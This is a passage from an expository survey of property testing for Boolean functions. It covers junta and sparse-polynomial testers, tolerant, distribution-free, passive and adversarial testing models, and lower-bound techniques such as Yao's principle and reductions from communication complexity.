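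The functions in the lower-bound proof have a random set of address bits, which make up a constant fraction of all n bits. The values of the address bits select one of exponentially many small functions, each of which depends on a few bits from a hidden pool. In one family, the address bits and the pool together contain at most k bits. In the other, the pool is slightly larger, so the total exceeds k. The tester has to find out how large the pool is.

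Two queries reveal something about the pool only if they select the same small function, so they must agree on every address bit. A non-adaptive tester has no information about which bits those are. If two of its queries differ in more than a few places, they almost certainly select different functions, so each pair can check only a few candidates for the pool. A given pool bit also matters in only about one in √n/epsilon of the small functions, so the tester has to check each candidate about √n/epsilon times. Checking a number of candidates proportional to n therefore takes about n^(3/2)/epsilon queries, and k is proportional to n in this construction.

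An adaptive tester can find the address bits by binary search and hold them fixed. It can then redraw all the other bits at once and still query the same small function.

### Testing for trees, formulas and sparse polynomials

A junta tester checks whether f depends on only a few bits, but not how f combines them. One might also want to know whether f can be computed by a small decision tree, which reads one bit at a time and branches on its value, by a short formula such as an OR of s ANDs, or by a sparse polynomial, which is an XOR of at most s ANDs.

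Functions of these kinds can depend on every bit, but they are always close to juntas. For example, in an OR of ten ANDs, any AND of ten or more bits is 1 on at most one input in 1,024, so deleting all such ANDs changes the formula's value on less than 1% of inputs. The remaining ANDs have at most nine bits each, so the new formula depends on at most 90 bits.

Learning this junta to check its form usually requires identifying its bits, which brings log n back into the query count. Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues avoided this in 2007 with a method called testing by implicit learning. Servedio (2010) describes its three steps in *Testing by implicit learning*.

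First, the tester splits the bits into random blocks and finds the blocks that matter, as in junta testing. If f has the property, each of these blocks probably contains just one bit with a noticeable effect.

Next, the tester collects examples of how f's value depends on the important bits. It draws a random input z and finds the value of the important bit in each block, without knowing which bit that is. Suppose a block consists of bits 3, 17, 40 and 88, and their values in z are 0, 1, 1 and 0. The tester redraws bits 3 and 88 several times on random inputs, then does the same with bits 17 and 40. If only redrawing the second pair ever changes f's value, the important bit is 17 or 40. Both are 1 in z, so the important bit's value is 1. The tester does this for every important block and records the resulting short string of values together with f(z).

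Finally, it searches through all functions of the required form on that small number of bits, and accepts if one of them fits all the examples. The search makes no queries, but it takes time exponential in s. For sparse polynomials, a learning algorithm later replaced the search and made the running time polynomial.

The first testers of this kind needed about s⁴/epsilon² queries for decision trees, formulas and sparse polynomials of size s. Testing decision trees and formulas now takes about s/epsilon queries. Nader Bshouty's *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) uses Sağlam's bounds to show that its testers for these classes are within logarithmic factors of optimal.

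### Removing the factor in front of 1/epsilon

These query counts multiply 1/epsilon by the size of the function. Bshouty and Haddad's testers for k-juntas and several other classes avoid multiplying the two.

The factor arises when the tester checks its reduced description F, a function of one bit per block, against f. This check needs on the order of 1/epsilon random inputs, and the tester looks up the values of all k important bits for each one. Bshouty and Haddad draw only about log₂(1/epsilon) random inputs, look up the important bits in those, and compare f and F on every XOR of these inputs. The important bits of an XOR are the XORs of values the tester already knows, so finding them takes no further queries.

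With k = 5, ten random inputs need 50 look-ups and provide 1,023 inputs for the comparison, whereas looking up the bits in 1,023 separate inputs would take 5,115. The 1,023 inputs are only pairwise independent, but that is enough for Chebyshev's inequality. If f and F disagree on 1% of inputs, the comparison has less than a 10% chance of missing every disagreement.

Finding the important blocks also used to take about k/epsilon rounds. But in a k-junta, every relevant bit has influence at least 2/2^k, so on the order of k·2^k rounds find them all, regardless of epsilon. The table omits constant factors and, except in the first row, logarithmic ones. The Fourier degree is the size of the largest set of bits with a non-zero Fourier coefficient, and a decision tree of depth d has Fourier degree at most d.

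| Class | Earlier query count | Bshouty and Haddad |
|---|---|---|
| k-juntas | k·log k + k/epsilon | k·2^k + 1/epsilon |
| Functions of Fourier degree at most d | 4^d + 2^d/epsilon | 4^d + 1/epsilon |
| XORs of at most s ANDs of at most d bits each | s·2^d + s/epsilon | s·2^d + 1/epsilon |

For juntas, the exchange saves queries only when k is small or epsilon is tiny. At k = 5 and epsilon = 0.1%, the formulas give about 1,160 queries for the newer tester and 5,000 for the older one. At k = 20, the term k·2^k alone is 21 million, and the older tester needs fewer queries until epsilon falls below about one in a million. For sparse polynomials with no limit on the degree, the query count is of order 1/epsilon once epsilon is below 1/s^8.422, which is one in 264 million for s = 10.

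### How the verdict can mislead

A function that passes as a k-junta may have many more than k relevant bits. Suppose f equals the first bit, except that it takes the opposite value when bits 2 to 21 are all 1. It has 21 relevant bits, but it differs from the first bit on only one input in about a million. In 680 rounds, the tester has less than a 0.2% chance of detecting any of the other 20 bits. The tester is correct to accept f because f is so close to a 1-junta.

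Random queries can also miss a function's dependence on a single named bit. If a decision rule ignores an attribute except in one case in a thousand, 299 random pairs of inputs that differ only in that attribute have a 74% chance of missing the dependence, even if the attribute alone settles the outcome in those rare cases. When f returns real numbers, imprecise answers can also hide a dependence. Arora and colleagues point out that a linear function with k large coefficients and one tiny one can look exactly like a function of k variables, because the last term is smaller than the error in each answer.

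When input bits are correlated, a function's output can track a bit it does not depend on. Suppose bit 1 records which of two groups a person belongs to, bit 2 records where they live, and in each group the two bits agree for 95% of people. Let f equal bit 2. Flipping bit 1 never changes f, so every pair of queries that differ only in bit 1 will correctly show no dependence on it. Yet f is 1 for 95% of the people in one group and 5% of those in the other. Removing bit 1 from the rule does little to reduce this gap, because bit 2 carries almost the same information.

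Correlation can also make the tester reject a function that is simple in practice. Blais proved the guarantee for inputs whose bits are independent, though a bit may be 1 more often than 0, or less often. If f is the XOR of bits 1 and 2, it is at distance 1/2 from every 1-junta when all inputs count equally, so the tester rejects it for k = 1. Among the people just described, f is 0 for 95%, so the constant 0, which uses no bits, would be wrong for only 5%.

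## Near misses, unknown input distributions and passive samples

The testers described so far guarantee acceptance only for functions that have the property exactly. They also weight every input equally, and they need to be able to query any input of a function that never changes. In practice, one of these assumptions often fails. Depending on the property, working without it takes anywhere from almost no extra queries to exponentially many.

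### Functions that are nearly right

If a linear function on 100 bits has its value flipped on 0.1% of inputs, each round of the three-query linearity test rejects the altered function with probability about 0.3%. The 37 rounds that are enough for epsilon = 1% therefore reject it about one time in ten, and 1,000 rounds reject it 95% of the time. Tests that make more queries per round are more sensitive to such errors. If a random 0.1% of the values of a degree-10 polynomial over bits are wrong, a round of the degree test makes 2,048 queries, hits two wrong values on average, and rejects with probability 49%.

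Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld introduced tolerant testing to handle near misses. A tolerant tester has two thresholds, epsilon₁ < epsilon₂. It must accept every function within epsilon₁ of the property and reject every function that is epsilon₂-far from it, each with probability at least 2/3. Ordinary testing is the case epsilon₁ = 0. Tolerant testing is essentially the same problem as estimating f's distance from the property, because repeated runs of a tester that works for every pair of thresholds can narrow down the distance.

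Many ordinary testers already have a little tolerance. Levi (2020), in *On Tolerant Testing and Tolerant Junta Testing*, recalls that this is true whenever each query, taken alone, is uniformly random. The chance that q such queries include a wrong value is at most q times the share of wrong values. For 111 queries and 0.1% wrong values, this bound is about 11%.

The number of failed rounds in a linearity test indicates how far f is from linear, because when that distance is small, each round fails with probability close to three times the distance. In 300 rounds, a function within 0.1% of linear fails on average at most about once, and a function 1% away fails about nine times. A tester that rejects after five or more failures is wrong less than 7% of the time in either case.

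Some properties with fast ordinary tests have no fast tolerant test. Fischer and Fortnow, in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, give a simple example with numbers instead of bits. A table lists m − 1 copies of a function f from {1, …, m} to itself, followed by one copy of its inverse g. An ordinary tester checks at random places that the copies of f agree and that f(g(i)) = g(f(i)) = i. A tolerant tester must also accept a table in which the copy of g is garbage, because g takes up only 1/m of the entries. It must therefore determine from f alone whether f has an inverse, which takes many queries.

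Their construction for bits follows the same plan. The table contains many copies of a string that should consist of two palindromes placed end to end. Testing a string of length L for this form takes on the order of √L queries. The rest of the table holds a proof that the string has this form, which lets an ordinary tester check the table with a constant number of queries. The proof fills a vanishing share of the table, so a tolerant tester can't rely on it and needs at least N^c queries for some constant c > 0, where N is the number of entries. Levi raised this lower bound to nearly N queries, for a property that ordinary testers can still check with a constant number.

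### Tolerant tests for juntas and monotone functions

Fischer and Fortnow designed their properties to be hard, but tolerant testing also takes many queries for natural properties. *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2023) proves that a non-adaptive tester needs 2^(c·√k) queries to tell functions within 10% of a k-junta from functions 20% away. For monotonicity with a constant gap between the thresholds, the bound is 2^(c·n^(1/4)). Without tolerance, non-adaptive testers need only about k^(3/2) queries for k-juntas and √n for monotonicity.

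The hard functions resemble those for ordinary non-adaptive junta testing, where hidden address bits select one of many small functions. Here a tester can distinguish the near and far families only if it queries the same small function at two inputs that differ in many places, and it almost never finds such a pair without knowing the address bits.

For juntas, *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024) gives a non-adaptive tester that matches the bound up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions* (Chen, Patel and Servedio, 2025) gives an adaptive tester that reduces the exponent from about √k to about k^(1/3). At k = 1,000, the exponent falls from about 32 to 10, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

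It is unclear whether adaptive testers need close to that many queries. The best lower bound, by Xi Chen and Shyamal Patel, is k^(c·log(1/gap)), where the gap is epsilon₂ − epsilon₁. Their near functions look random, except that in each block of inputs sharing the same k chosen bits, the function equals 1 on an odd number of inputs. This brings the function slightly closer to a junta, but a tester can detect it only by querying a whole block, and the tester is not given the bits that define the blocks. For a constant gap, the bound is only polynomial in k. According to *Quantum Advantage in Tolerant Junta Testing*, nobody has shown that distinguishing a distance of 1% from a distance of 49% takes more than polynomially many queries.

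Quantum queries make the problem much easier. A single quantum query can draw a set S of input bits with probability f̂(S)², the square of the function's Fourier coefficient on S. A quantum tester needs only on the order of k·log k queries if epsilon₂ is a constant more than four times epsilon₁.

For monotonicity with a constant gap, the best known method is to learn the function, which takes about 2^(√n) queries. With a wider gap, polynomially many queries are enough for the distance estimate of Pallavoor and colleagues to separate functions within epsilon of monotone from functions about √n·epsilon away. Levi makes a similar compromise for juntas, with a tester that uses a number of queries polynomial in k to tell functions close to a k-junta from functions far from every 2k-junta.

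### Inputs from an unknown distribution

In distribution-free testing, the distance between f and a function g is the probability that they disagree on a random input from D, the unknown distribution of the inputs f receives. The tester can sample from D and query f on any input, and it must work for every D. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron defined the model, and Halevy and Kushilevitz worked out how many samples and queries it requires for several basic properties of functions.

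Linearity can still be tested with few queries. The tester first runs the ordinary linearity test. If f fails, it isn't linear, so rejecting it is correct whatever D is. If f passes, it agrees with some linear function g on most of the table. As in the real-valued case, the tester then compares f with g at about 1/epsilon samples p from D, estimating g(p) as f(p + x) + f(x) for a random x.

For juntas, too, adaptive testers still need only about (k·log k)/epsilon queries, but Bshouty and Haddad cite a lower bound of order 2^(k/3) for non-adaptive testers. At k = 60, this bound is about a million, compared with 465 for k^(3/2), the ordinary non-adaptive figure.

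Halevy and Kushilevitz showed that testing monotonicity on the n-dimensional Boolean cube under an unknown distribution takes at least 2^(c·n) queries for some constant c > 0. Under the uniform distribution, a function far from monotone has many violated edges. An unknown distribution can put its weight on an exponentially small fraction of the cube, and a function can then be far from monotone even though almost no edges violate monotonicity. If the tester samples one input of a violated pair, it still doesn't know where the other input lies.

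Conjunctions, which are ANDs of input bits or their negations, also become harder to test. When every input counts equally, about 1/epsilon queries are enough, because an AND of many bits is almost always 0 and only short ANDs need checking. If D gives more weight to inputs on which most bits are 1, long ANDs need checking too.

Glasner and Servedio (2009), in *Distribution-Free Testing Lower Bounds for Basic Boolean Functions*, built hard cases from triples of inputs a, b and c, where c has a 1 exactly where both a and b do. For example, a = 001111 and b = 110011 give c = 000011. A conjunction that is 1 on a and b must also be 1 on c. In the far family, f is 1 on a and b but 0 on c, and the input distribution D gives all three the same weight, so f is at distance at least 1/3 from every conjunction. In the other family, f is a conjunction that is 1 on b and 0 on a and c, and D never produces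 a but produces b twice as often as c.

Samples from the two families look the same. Two thirds of them have few zeros and the value 1, and one third have twice as many zeros and the value 0. A tester that has received c would have to guess how c's zeros divide between a and b to expose the far family. Glasner and Servedio proved that exposing it takes at least on the order of (n/log n)^(1/5) queries and samples. Later work raised the bound to about n^(1/3), which is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

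### Testers that can abstain

Checking that D is uniform before running an ordinary tester is impractical for large n. A distribution that is uniform on a secret half of the inputs looks exactly like the uniform one until a sample repeats, which takes around 10^15 samples at n = 100.

*Testable Testing* proposes a compromise called distribution-robust testing. The tester must give a verdict if D is the expected distribution. If D is any other distribution, the tester may abstain, and it may give a wrong verdict only with small probability.

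For conjunctions, such a tester can first learn a conjunction h assuming that D is uniform, then compare f with h on samples from D. This rejects every f that is far from a conjunction under D, but it may also reject a genuine conjunction if D isn't uniform. The tester therefore repeats the procedure with uniform inputs that it draws itself, and abstains if the two results differ. A genuine conjunction passes the second run, so the tester rejects it only because of sampling error.

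Testing conjunctions takes only about 1/epsilon queries, as in the ordinary setting, when a more efficient procedure replaces learning. For monotonicity, the best robust tester still uses about 2^(√n) queries, and non-adaptive testers need at least 2^(c·n^(1/4)), even though they may abstain.

### Random samples only

Sometimes the tester can't choose inputs, for instance because it has only a record of past inputs and outputs. A sample-based, or passive, tester receives random inputs together with f's values on them. In the basic version, these inputs are drawn uniformly.

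In linearity testing, each sample gives one linear equation in n unknowns, one for each input bit, indicating whether that bit belongs to the XOR. If the sampled inputs are linearly independent, meaning that no group of them adds up to zero, some linear function fits whatever values f takes on them, so the samples provide no evidence about whether f is linear. At n = 100, 90 random inputs are independent with probability above 99.9%. The three-query test avoids this problem by choosing x + y as its third input, which makes the three inputs dependent.

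A passive tester has to wait for linear dependencies among its samples to appear by chance. After n + 10 samples, the resulting equations almost always determine a single candidate g, which the tester compares with f on fresh samples. With epsilon = 1%, 110 fresh samples are enough. The tester therefore uses 220 samples at n = 100 and 10,120 at n = 10,000, whereas the three-query test needs 111 queries in both cases. For polynomials of degree d, the number of samples grows as n^d. A quadratic on 100 bits has 5,051 possible terms, so a passive tester needs about that many samples, while a round of the ordinary degree-2 test makes eight queries.

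Balcan, Blais, Blum and Yang proposed active testing, a setting between these two. The tester receives a large pool of random inputs without their values and chooses which of them to query. Alon, Hod and Weinstein proved in *On Active and Passive Testing* (2013) that testing linearity in this setting takes on the order of n/log n queries if the pool's size is polynomial in n. A larger pool contains smaller groups of inputs that add up to zero. At n = 100, a pool of a million inputs almost certainly contains six that add up to zero but no five that do.

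Choosing queries from a pool helps much more when testing whether a function is symmetric, meaning that its value depends only on the number of ones in the input. A passive tester has no evidence about symmetry until two of its samples have the same number of ones. The number of ones varies by about √n, so by the birthday paradox the first such pair appears after about n^(1/4) samples. An active tester can pick such pairs from the pool, so it needs a constant number of queries.

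A passive tester for k-juntas needs at least on the order of 2^(k/2) + k·log n samples. Until two samples agree on all k relevant bits, any values fit some function of those bits. Those bits have 2^k possible settings, so the first agreement takes about 2^(k/2) samples. The k·log n term also applies to active testers. The ordinary junta tester avoids it by redrawing whole blocks of bits, which it can do only if it chooses its own inputs.

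### Functions that are almost always 0

A function that picks out promising drug molecules might output 1 on one input in a billion. Its distance from the constant 0 function is then one billionth. The constant 0 function is monotone, linear and a 0-junta, so for any ordinary epsilon a tester may accept the drug function as having all three properties.

*Relative-error monotonicity testing* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2024) defines the relative distance of f from g as the number of inputs on which they disagree, divided by the number on which f is 1. When f is rarely 1, random queries would almost never find such an input, so the tester can also draw random inputs on which f is 1.

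To test monotonicity, the tester draws such an input x, changes one of its zeros to a one, and rejects if f drops to 0. Few neighbours need checking, because if f is monotone and x has z zeros, f must be 1 on all 2^z inputs at or above x, so z is at most log₂ M. If x has more than 2·log₂ M zeros, there are more than M² inputs at or above it and f is 1 on at most M of them, so f is almost certainly 0 on a random one, which violates monotonicity. Otherwise, x has at most 2·log₂ M neighbours above it. In total, the tester needs on the order of (log M)/epsilon queries and samples. If n = 1,000 and f is 1 on about a million inputs, log₂ M is about 20.

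The same paper proves that non-adaptive testers need at least log M queries, up to smaller logarithmic factors, over a wide range of M. It also proves a lower bound of about (log M)^(2/3) for adaptive testers. Chen and colleagues later raised the adaptive bound to about (log M)^(1 − c) for every constant c > 0, using their many-level functions for ordinary monotonicity. When M is exponential in n, relative-error testing therefore takes nearly n queries, compared with about √n for ordinary testing.

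### Answers that change during the test

In a model by Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma, an adversary erases or alters t entries of the table after each answer. The tester sees a blank where an entry was erased, but can't tell when a value has been altered. The model covers someone who destroys records during a fraud investigation, as well as systems that react to being observed, such as a navigation app that changes its traffic estimates in response to queries.

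Against a linearity tester, the adversary can erase every input that is a sum of inputs the tester has already queried. There are at most 2^i such sums after i queries, so the adversary can do this for about log₂ t queries. Until then, the queried inputs are linearly independent, and the tester learns as little from the answers as it would from passive samples. If t is a million, roughly the first 20 queries are useless. This explains the log t term in the optimal query count, log t + 1/epsilon.

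*Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues, 2023) uses the same strategy to prove a lower bound of order (log t)^d for polynomials of degree d over bits. Minzer and Zheng's tester in *Adversarial Low Degree Testing* (2023) matches this bound up to a constant factor in the exponent. The difficulty disappears if the tester receives 2^(d+1) answers at a time before the adversary can act, which lets it run a whole round of the ordinary test.

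Testing whether a list is sorted is far more vulnerable to erasures. In the list 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5, ..., half of the entries must change, but each entry is out of order only with its partner. If an adversary erases the partner of every entry the tester reads, the tester sees only answers that fit a sorted list. Kalemaj and colleagues proved that even one erasure per query makes sortedness impossible to test with any number of queries. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues showed that testing becomes possible again if the adversary makes at most epsilon erasures per query, up to a constant factor. At epsilon = 1%, that is roughly one erasure for every 100 queries.

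The limit of order epsilon²·N on t applies to almost every property, not only to linearity. Arora and colleagues derive it from Fischer's proof that testers need 1/epsilon queries. The tester is unlikely to reach the hidden faults in its first 1/epsilon queries or so, and if t exceeds the limit, the adversary can erase all of them in that time.

An easier variant allows erasures only before the test begins. For this setting, *Testing forbidden order-pattern properties on hypergrids* (2025) gives optimal monotonicity testers for real-valued functions on grids. These testers work for any fraction of erased entries, whereas earlier testers worked only if that fraction was small compared with epsilon.

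The table omits constant factors, including those in exponents, and most logarithmic ones. Where epsilon does not appear, it is constant.

| Broken assumption | Model | Queries or samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| f has the property exactly or is far from it | Tolerant | k-juntas: 2^(√k) non-adaptive, at most 2^(k^(1/3)) adaptive. Monotonicity: between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n) non-adaptive |
| All inputs count equally | Distribution-free | Linearity: 1/epsilon. k-juntas: k/epsilon adaptive, 2^k non-adaptive. Conjunctions: n^(1/3). Monotonicity: 2^n |
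| The input distribution is the expected one | Distribution-robust (may abstain) | Conjunctions: 1/epsilon. Monotonicity: between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n) non-adaptive |
| The tester chooses its inputs | Sample-based (passive) | Linearity: n + 1/epsilon. Degree d: n^d |
| The tester can query inputs outside a random pool | Active | Linearity: n/log n. Symmetric functions: constant |
| f is 1 on a noticeable share of inputs | Relative-error | Monotonicity: (log M)/epsilon, where f is 1 on M inputs |
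| The table stays fixed | Online adversary, t changes per answer | Linearity: log t + 1/epsilon. Degree d: between (log t)^d and (log t)^(3d + 3). Sorted lists: impossible at t = 1 |

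## Proving that a property needs many queries

A single good tester shows that a property is easy to test, so proving that a property is hard to test requires ruling out every possible tester. Lower bounds on query complexity do this even for testers with unlimited computing time.

### Yao's principle

Every tester that makes too few queries fails on some function, but different testers may fail on different functions. Yao's principle lets a single proof cover all the testers. If a function can be drawn at random so that every deterministic tester with q queries errs with probability above 1/3, then every randomised tester with q queries errs with probability above 1/3 on at least one function.

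A randomised tester is a random choice among deterministic ones, because fixing its coin tosses in advance makes it deterministic. Each deterministic tester errs with probability above 1/3 on the random function, so averaging over the coin tosses shows that the randomised tester does too. Its error must therefore exceed 1/3 on at least one particular function, because otherwise its average error over the functions would be at most 1/3.

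Raskhodnikova works through a small case, the property that contains only the all-zero function. Epsilon is 1%, and the function's table is divided into 100 equal blocks. If a coin toss lands heads, f is 0 everywhere. If it lands tails, f is 1 on one randomly chosen block and 0 elsewhere, so it is at distance 1% from the property.

Now take any deterministic tester that makes 33 queries. As long as every answer is 0, its next query is fixed in advance, so it reads the same 33 entries whenever it finds no 1. There are two possibilities for its verdict after 33 zeros:

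- If it rejects, it is wrong whenever the coin shows heads, which has probability 1/2.
- If it accepts, it is wrong whenever the block of ones is among the 67 or more blocks that it did not read. This has probability at least 1/2 × 67/100 = 33.5%.

Both figures are above 1/3, so every tester needs at least 34 queries. Adaptivity doesn't help, since a run of zeros gives the tester nothing to adapt to.

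Most proofs use two distributions, one on functions that have the property and one on epsilon-far functions. If every deterministic procedure with q queries accepts functions from the two distributions with probabilities that differ by less than 1/3, then q queries are not enough for any tester. The lower bounds for monotonicity are proved this way. So is the bound of 2^(d+1) queries for polynomials of degree d over bits, where the answers have exactly the same distribution in both cases. When the distributions of answers match only approximately, the proof needs more care with adaptive testers, because they can sometimes amplify a small difference by a factor of almost 2^q.

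Goldreich (2016) points out in *Notes for Lower Bounds Techniques* that every true lower bound on query complexity can be proved by fixing one pair of distributions for all testers. This follows from John von Neumann's minimax theorem in game theory.

### From communication to queries

A function is k-linear if it is the XOR of exactly k of its n input bits. Goldreich conjectured that testing this property takes at least on the order of k queries, but could prove this only for non-adaptive testers. Blais, Brody and Matulef (2012) proved the conjecture in *Property Testing Lower Bounds Via Communication Complexity*. Their new method uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something that depends on both of their inputs. They showed that a tester with few queries would let the parties exchange fewer bits than the computation requires.

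Alice and Bob each hold a set of k/2 numbers between 1 and n, where k is even and at most n/2. They want to know whether their sets A and B are disjoint. They have unlimited computing power and see the same random coin tosses. Bala Kalyanasundaram and Georg Schnitger proved in 1992 that they still have to exchange on the order of k bits to be right with probability 2/3.

Suppose that some tester for k-linearity makes q queries. Alice and Bob can use it as follows:

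1. Alice takes the function f_A, the XOR of the input bits whose numbers are in A. Bob takes f_B, the XOR of the bits in B.
2. Both run the tester, with the same coin tosses, on the function h = f_A + f_B.
3. Whenever the tester queries an input x, Alice sends f_A(x) and Bob sends f_B(x). Each adds the two bits to get h(x).
4. They conclude that the sets are disjoint if the tester accepts.

Bits in both sets cancel, so h is the XOR of the bits in exactly one set. If A and B are disjoint, h is the XOR of k/2 + k/2 = k bits, and the tester accepts with probability at least 2/3. If the sets share j members, h is the XOR of k − 2j bits. Two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs, so h is at distance 1/2 from every k-linear function, and the tester rejects with probability at least 2/3. For example, when k = 4, the sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} give the XOR of all four bits, while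 {1, 2} and {2, 3} give the XOR of bits 1 and 3.

Each query takes two bits of communication, so Alice and Bob exchange 2q bits in total. Since disjointness requires on the order of k bits, q must also be at least on the order of k. The argument covers adaptive testers because Alice and Bob receive the same answers and so always agree on the next query.

By contrast, testing whether f is linear takes three queries a round, and the number of rounds does not grow with n. That test doesn't help Alice and Bob, because h is linear whether or not their sets overlap. The tester has to find out how many bits h depends on. Sağlam later proved that this takes at least on the order of k·log k queries, more than Blais and colleagues had shown.

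The bound also applies when k is above n/2. Adding the XOR of all n bits to f turns a k-linear function into an (n − k)-linear one, and each query to the new function takes one query to f. A tester for (n − k)-linearity would therefore also test k-linearity. This gives a lower bound on the order of min(k, n − k), so testing takes on the order of n queries when k is n/2. Goldreich uses such reductions between testing problems as a standalone method.

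Alice and Bob can combine their inputs in other ways too. In general, if a communication problem requires C bits and they can answer each query by exchanging B bits, testing takes at least C/B queries. One example is the property of being a linear function modulo 3 whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Alice and Bob each build such a function from their own set, using coefficient 1 for its members and 0 for all other numbers. The sum of the two functions has coefficient 2 exactly where the sets overlap, so if they overlap at all, the sum is at distance 2/3 from every function with the property. Testing this property therefore takes on the order of n queries, although a constant number is enough to test linearity modulo 3.

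With slightly larger sets, the method shows that testing whether f is a k-junta, or an XOR of at most k ANDs, takes at least on the order of k queries. It also shows that testing monotonicity takes at least on the order of n queries when f can take at least √n different values.

### Most properties of a given size

A bound of n queries is tiny compared with the table's N = 2^n entries. Some properties require a tester to read a constant fraction of the table. In 1998, Goldreich and colleagues used a counting argument to prove that this holds for almost every property that contains 2^(N/10) functions.

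The property consists of 2^(N/10) functions chosen at random. The proof compares a random member of the property with a completely random function.

A completely random function is almost certainly far from the property. At most 2^(0.82N) functions lie within distance 1/4 of any given function, so at most 2^(0.92N) lie within distance 1/4 of the property, which is at most a 2^(−0.08N) fraction of all functions.

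A tester that makes N/20 queries cannot tell a random member of the property from a random function. Its answers can form 2^(N/20) different patterns, and since the property has 2^(N/10) members, each pattern occurs in about 2^(N/20) of them. For large N, these counts are all so close to their average that a random member's answers look like coin tosses, just as a random function's do. This is true for every choice of N/20 inputs at once, so choosing each query based on earlier answers does not help. For functions of 20 bits, N/20 is more than 52,000 queries.

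The restriction on size matters. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each of the 2^N functions belongs to the property. Then almost certainly every function differs in at most two entries from one that belongs, so for any fixed epsilon and large N, a tester can accept without making any queries.

The counting argument shows that hard properties exist but doesn't give an example. Madhu Sudan found a simple one, the set of polynomials in one variable of degree at most N/2 over a field with N elements. Most functions are far from every polynomial in this set, so a tester should usually reject them. But any N/2 values fit some polynomial in the set, so a one-sided tester has to read more than half of the table before it can reject anything.

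### Small constraints that are hard to exploit

For Sudan's polynomials, no small set of entries ever proves that a function lacks the property. *Some 3CNF Properties Are Hard to Test* (Ben-Sasson, Harsha and Raskhodnikova, 2005) showed that testing can be hard even when such small proofs always exist. Each property in the paper consists of all tables of N bits that satisfy a fixed list of constraints, which the tester knows. Each constraint requires the XOR of three particular entries to be 0. Any table without the property violates some constraint, and querying that constraint's three entries proves it. But every tester needs on the order of N queries to find a violation, even in tables that are far from the property.

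The construction starts with random constraints, each on a constant number of entries, with every entry appearing in the same number of constraints. There are fewer constraints than entries, and almost certainly no constraint follows from the others, so for each constraint there are tables that violate it and satisfy all the rest. To draw a hard table, one picks a constraint at random and then a random table that violates only that constraint.

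Such a table is far from having the property, even though it fails only one constraint. Changing an entry in the failed constraint repairs that constraint but breaks the others that contain the same entry. Repairing those constraints breaks still others, and in a random list of constraints this process does not end until a constant fraction of the table has changed.

A tester that checks constraints one at a time has to check a constant fraction of them to have a good chance of finding the violated one. It could try to save queries by adding constraints together. If exactly one of the added constraints fails, their sum fails too, and any entry that appears in an even number of them cancels. If a sum of 1,000 constraints involved only ten entries, ten queries would check all 1,000.

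Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved that, for some small constants mu and delta, every sum of at least a fraction mu of the constraints still involves at least delta·N entries after cancellation. A tester that makes fewer than delta·N queries can therefore check only sums of fewer than a fraction mu of the constraints. Adding two sums that the tester can check gives another that it can check, so each constraint that appears in any of these sums appears in exactly half of them. Together, the sums therefore cover at most a fraction 2·mu of the constraints, and the tester finds the violation with probability at most 2·mu.

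This covers only testers that look for violated sums, but no other tester does better for properties defined by linear equations. Ben-Sasson and colleagues proved this with the conversion already described for linearity tests. The converted tester draws a random table v that has the property, reads the entries of its input that the original tester would have read on v, and rejects if those entries violate a constraint or a sum of constraints.

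The last step shortens the constraints to three entries each by adding new entries to the table. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 0 becomes x₁ + x₂ + z = 0 and z + x₃ + x₄ = 0, where z is a new entry. Three is the smallest number for which this can work, because on the order of √N queries are always enough when every constraint involves at most two entries.

Linear functions are also defined by constraints on three entries, f(x) + f(y) + f(x + y) = 0, but these constraints are highly redundant. At n = 10, a table of 1,024 entries has more than 174,000 of them, and all of them follow from just 1,014. A table therefore can't violate just one. If it is far from linear, it violates a noticeable share of them, so random checks soon find a violation. Daniel Spielman had suggested in a thesis on error-correcting codes that testing might require this kind of redundancy.

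The theorem describes how the number of queries grows, and gives no useful bound for tables of practical size. Ben-Sasson and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants, and the values in their proof guarantee only that the hard tables are at a distance of about 10^−105 from the property. The constraints are also random, and according to Ferreira Pinto, Palit and Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Computational Complexity in Property Testing*, nobody knows an explicit construction of the networks behind them. They avoid needing one by writing the list of constraints into the table itself, protected by an error-correcting code, next to many copies of the bits that should satisfy it. A single program can then check tables of every size, and testing still takes at least on the order of N/log N queries.

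### Every query cost occurs

Goldreich, Krivelevich and colleagues proved in *Hierarchy Theorems for Property Testing* that for every number q up to N, some property has a query complexity of q, up to a constant factor. The possible query complexities therefore have no large gaps between them.

Repeating a hard string produces such a property. Suppose that N is a million and the target is 1,000 queries. Take a property of strings with 1,000 entries that can't be tested without reading a constant fraction of the string, and let the new property consist of all tables made of 1,000 copies of one such string. A tester can read the first copy in full and check it, then compare 110 random entries of the table with the corresponding entries of the first copy. At epsilon = 1%, this takes 1,110 queries. A tester with far fewer queries can't exist, because each query to the repeated table is a query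 to the string, so the same tester would also work for a single string.

The number of queries can also depend on epsilon in almost any way. Goldreich (2018), in *Hierarchy Theorems for Testing Properties in Size-Oblivious Query Complexity*, places a hard string in a small part of the table and fills the rest with an easily recognised symbol. If the hard part takes up less than a fraction epsilon of the table, the tester can ignore it. As epsilon shrinks, the tester must check smaller hard parts, which can be chosen to require as many queries as desired. For example, some properties need exponentially many queries in 1/epsilon, but the number doesn't grow with N.

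Another hierarchy concerns adaptivity. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues cite a theorem that, for suitable k, some property takes about k queries if the tester can adapt its queries in k rounds, but about N/k² if it has only k − 1 rounds. If N is a million and k is 10, having one fewer round raises the number of queries from about 10 to about 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Their own theorems show that running time can exceed query complexity by almost any amount.

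### What separates testable from untestable properties

No known criterion separates all properties that need few queries from those that need many. A property with fewer functions is not always easier to test. The k-linear functions are a small subset of the linear functions, but they can be harder to test. A property can also need many queries even if each of its functions is simple to compute. The XOR of n/2 bits can be computed in one pass over the input with one bit of memory, yet testing whether a function has this form takes on the order of n queries.

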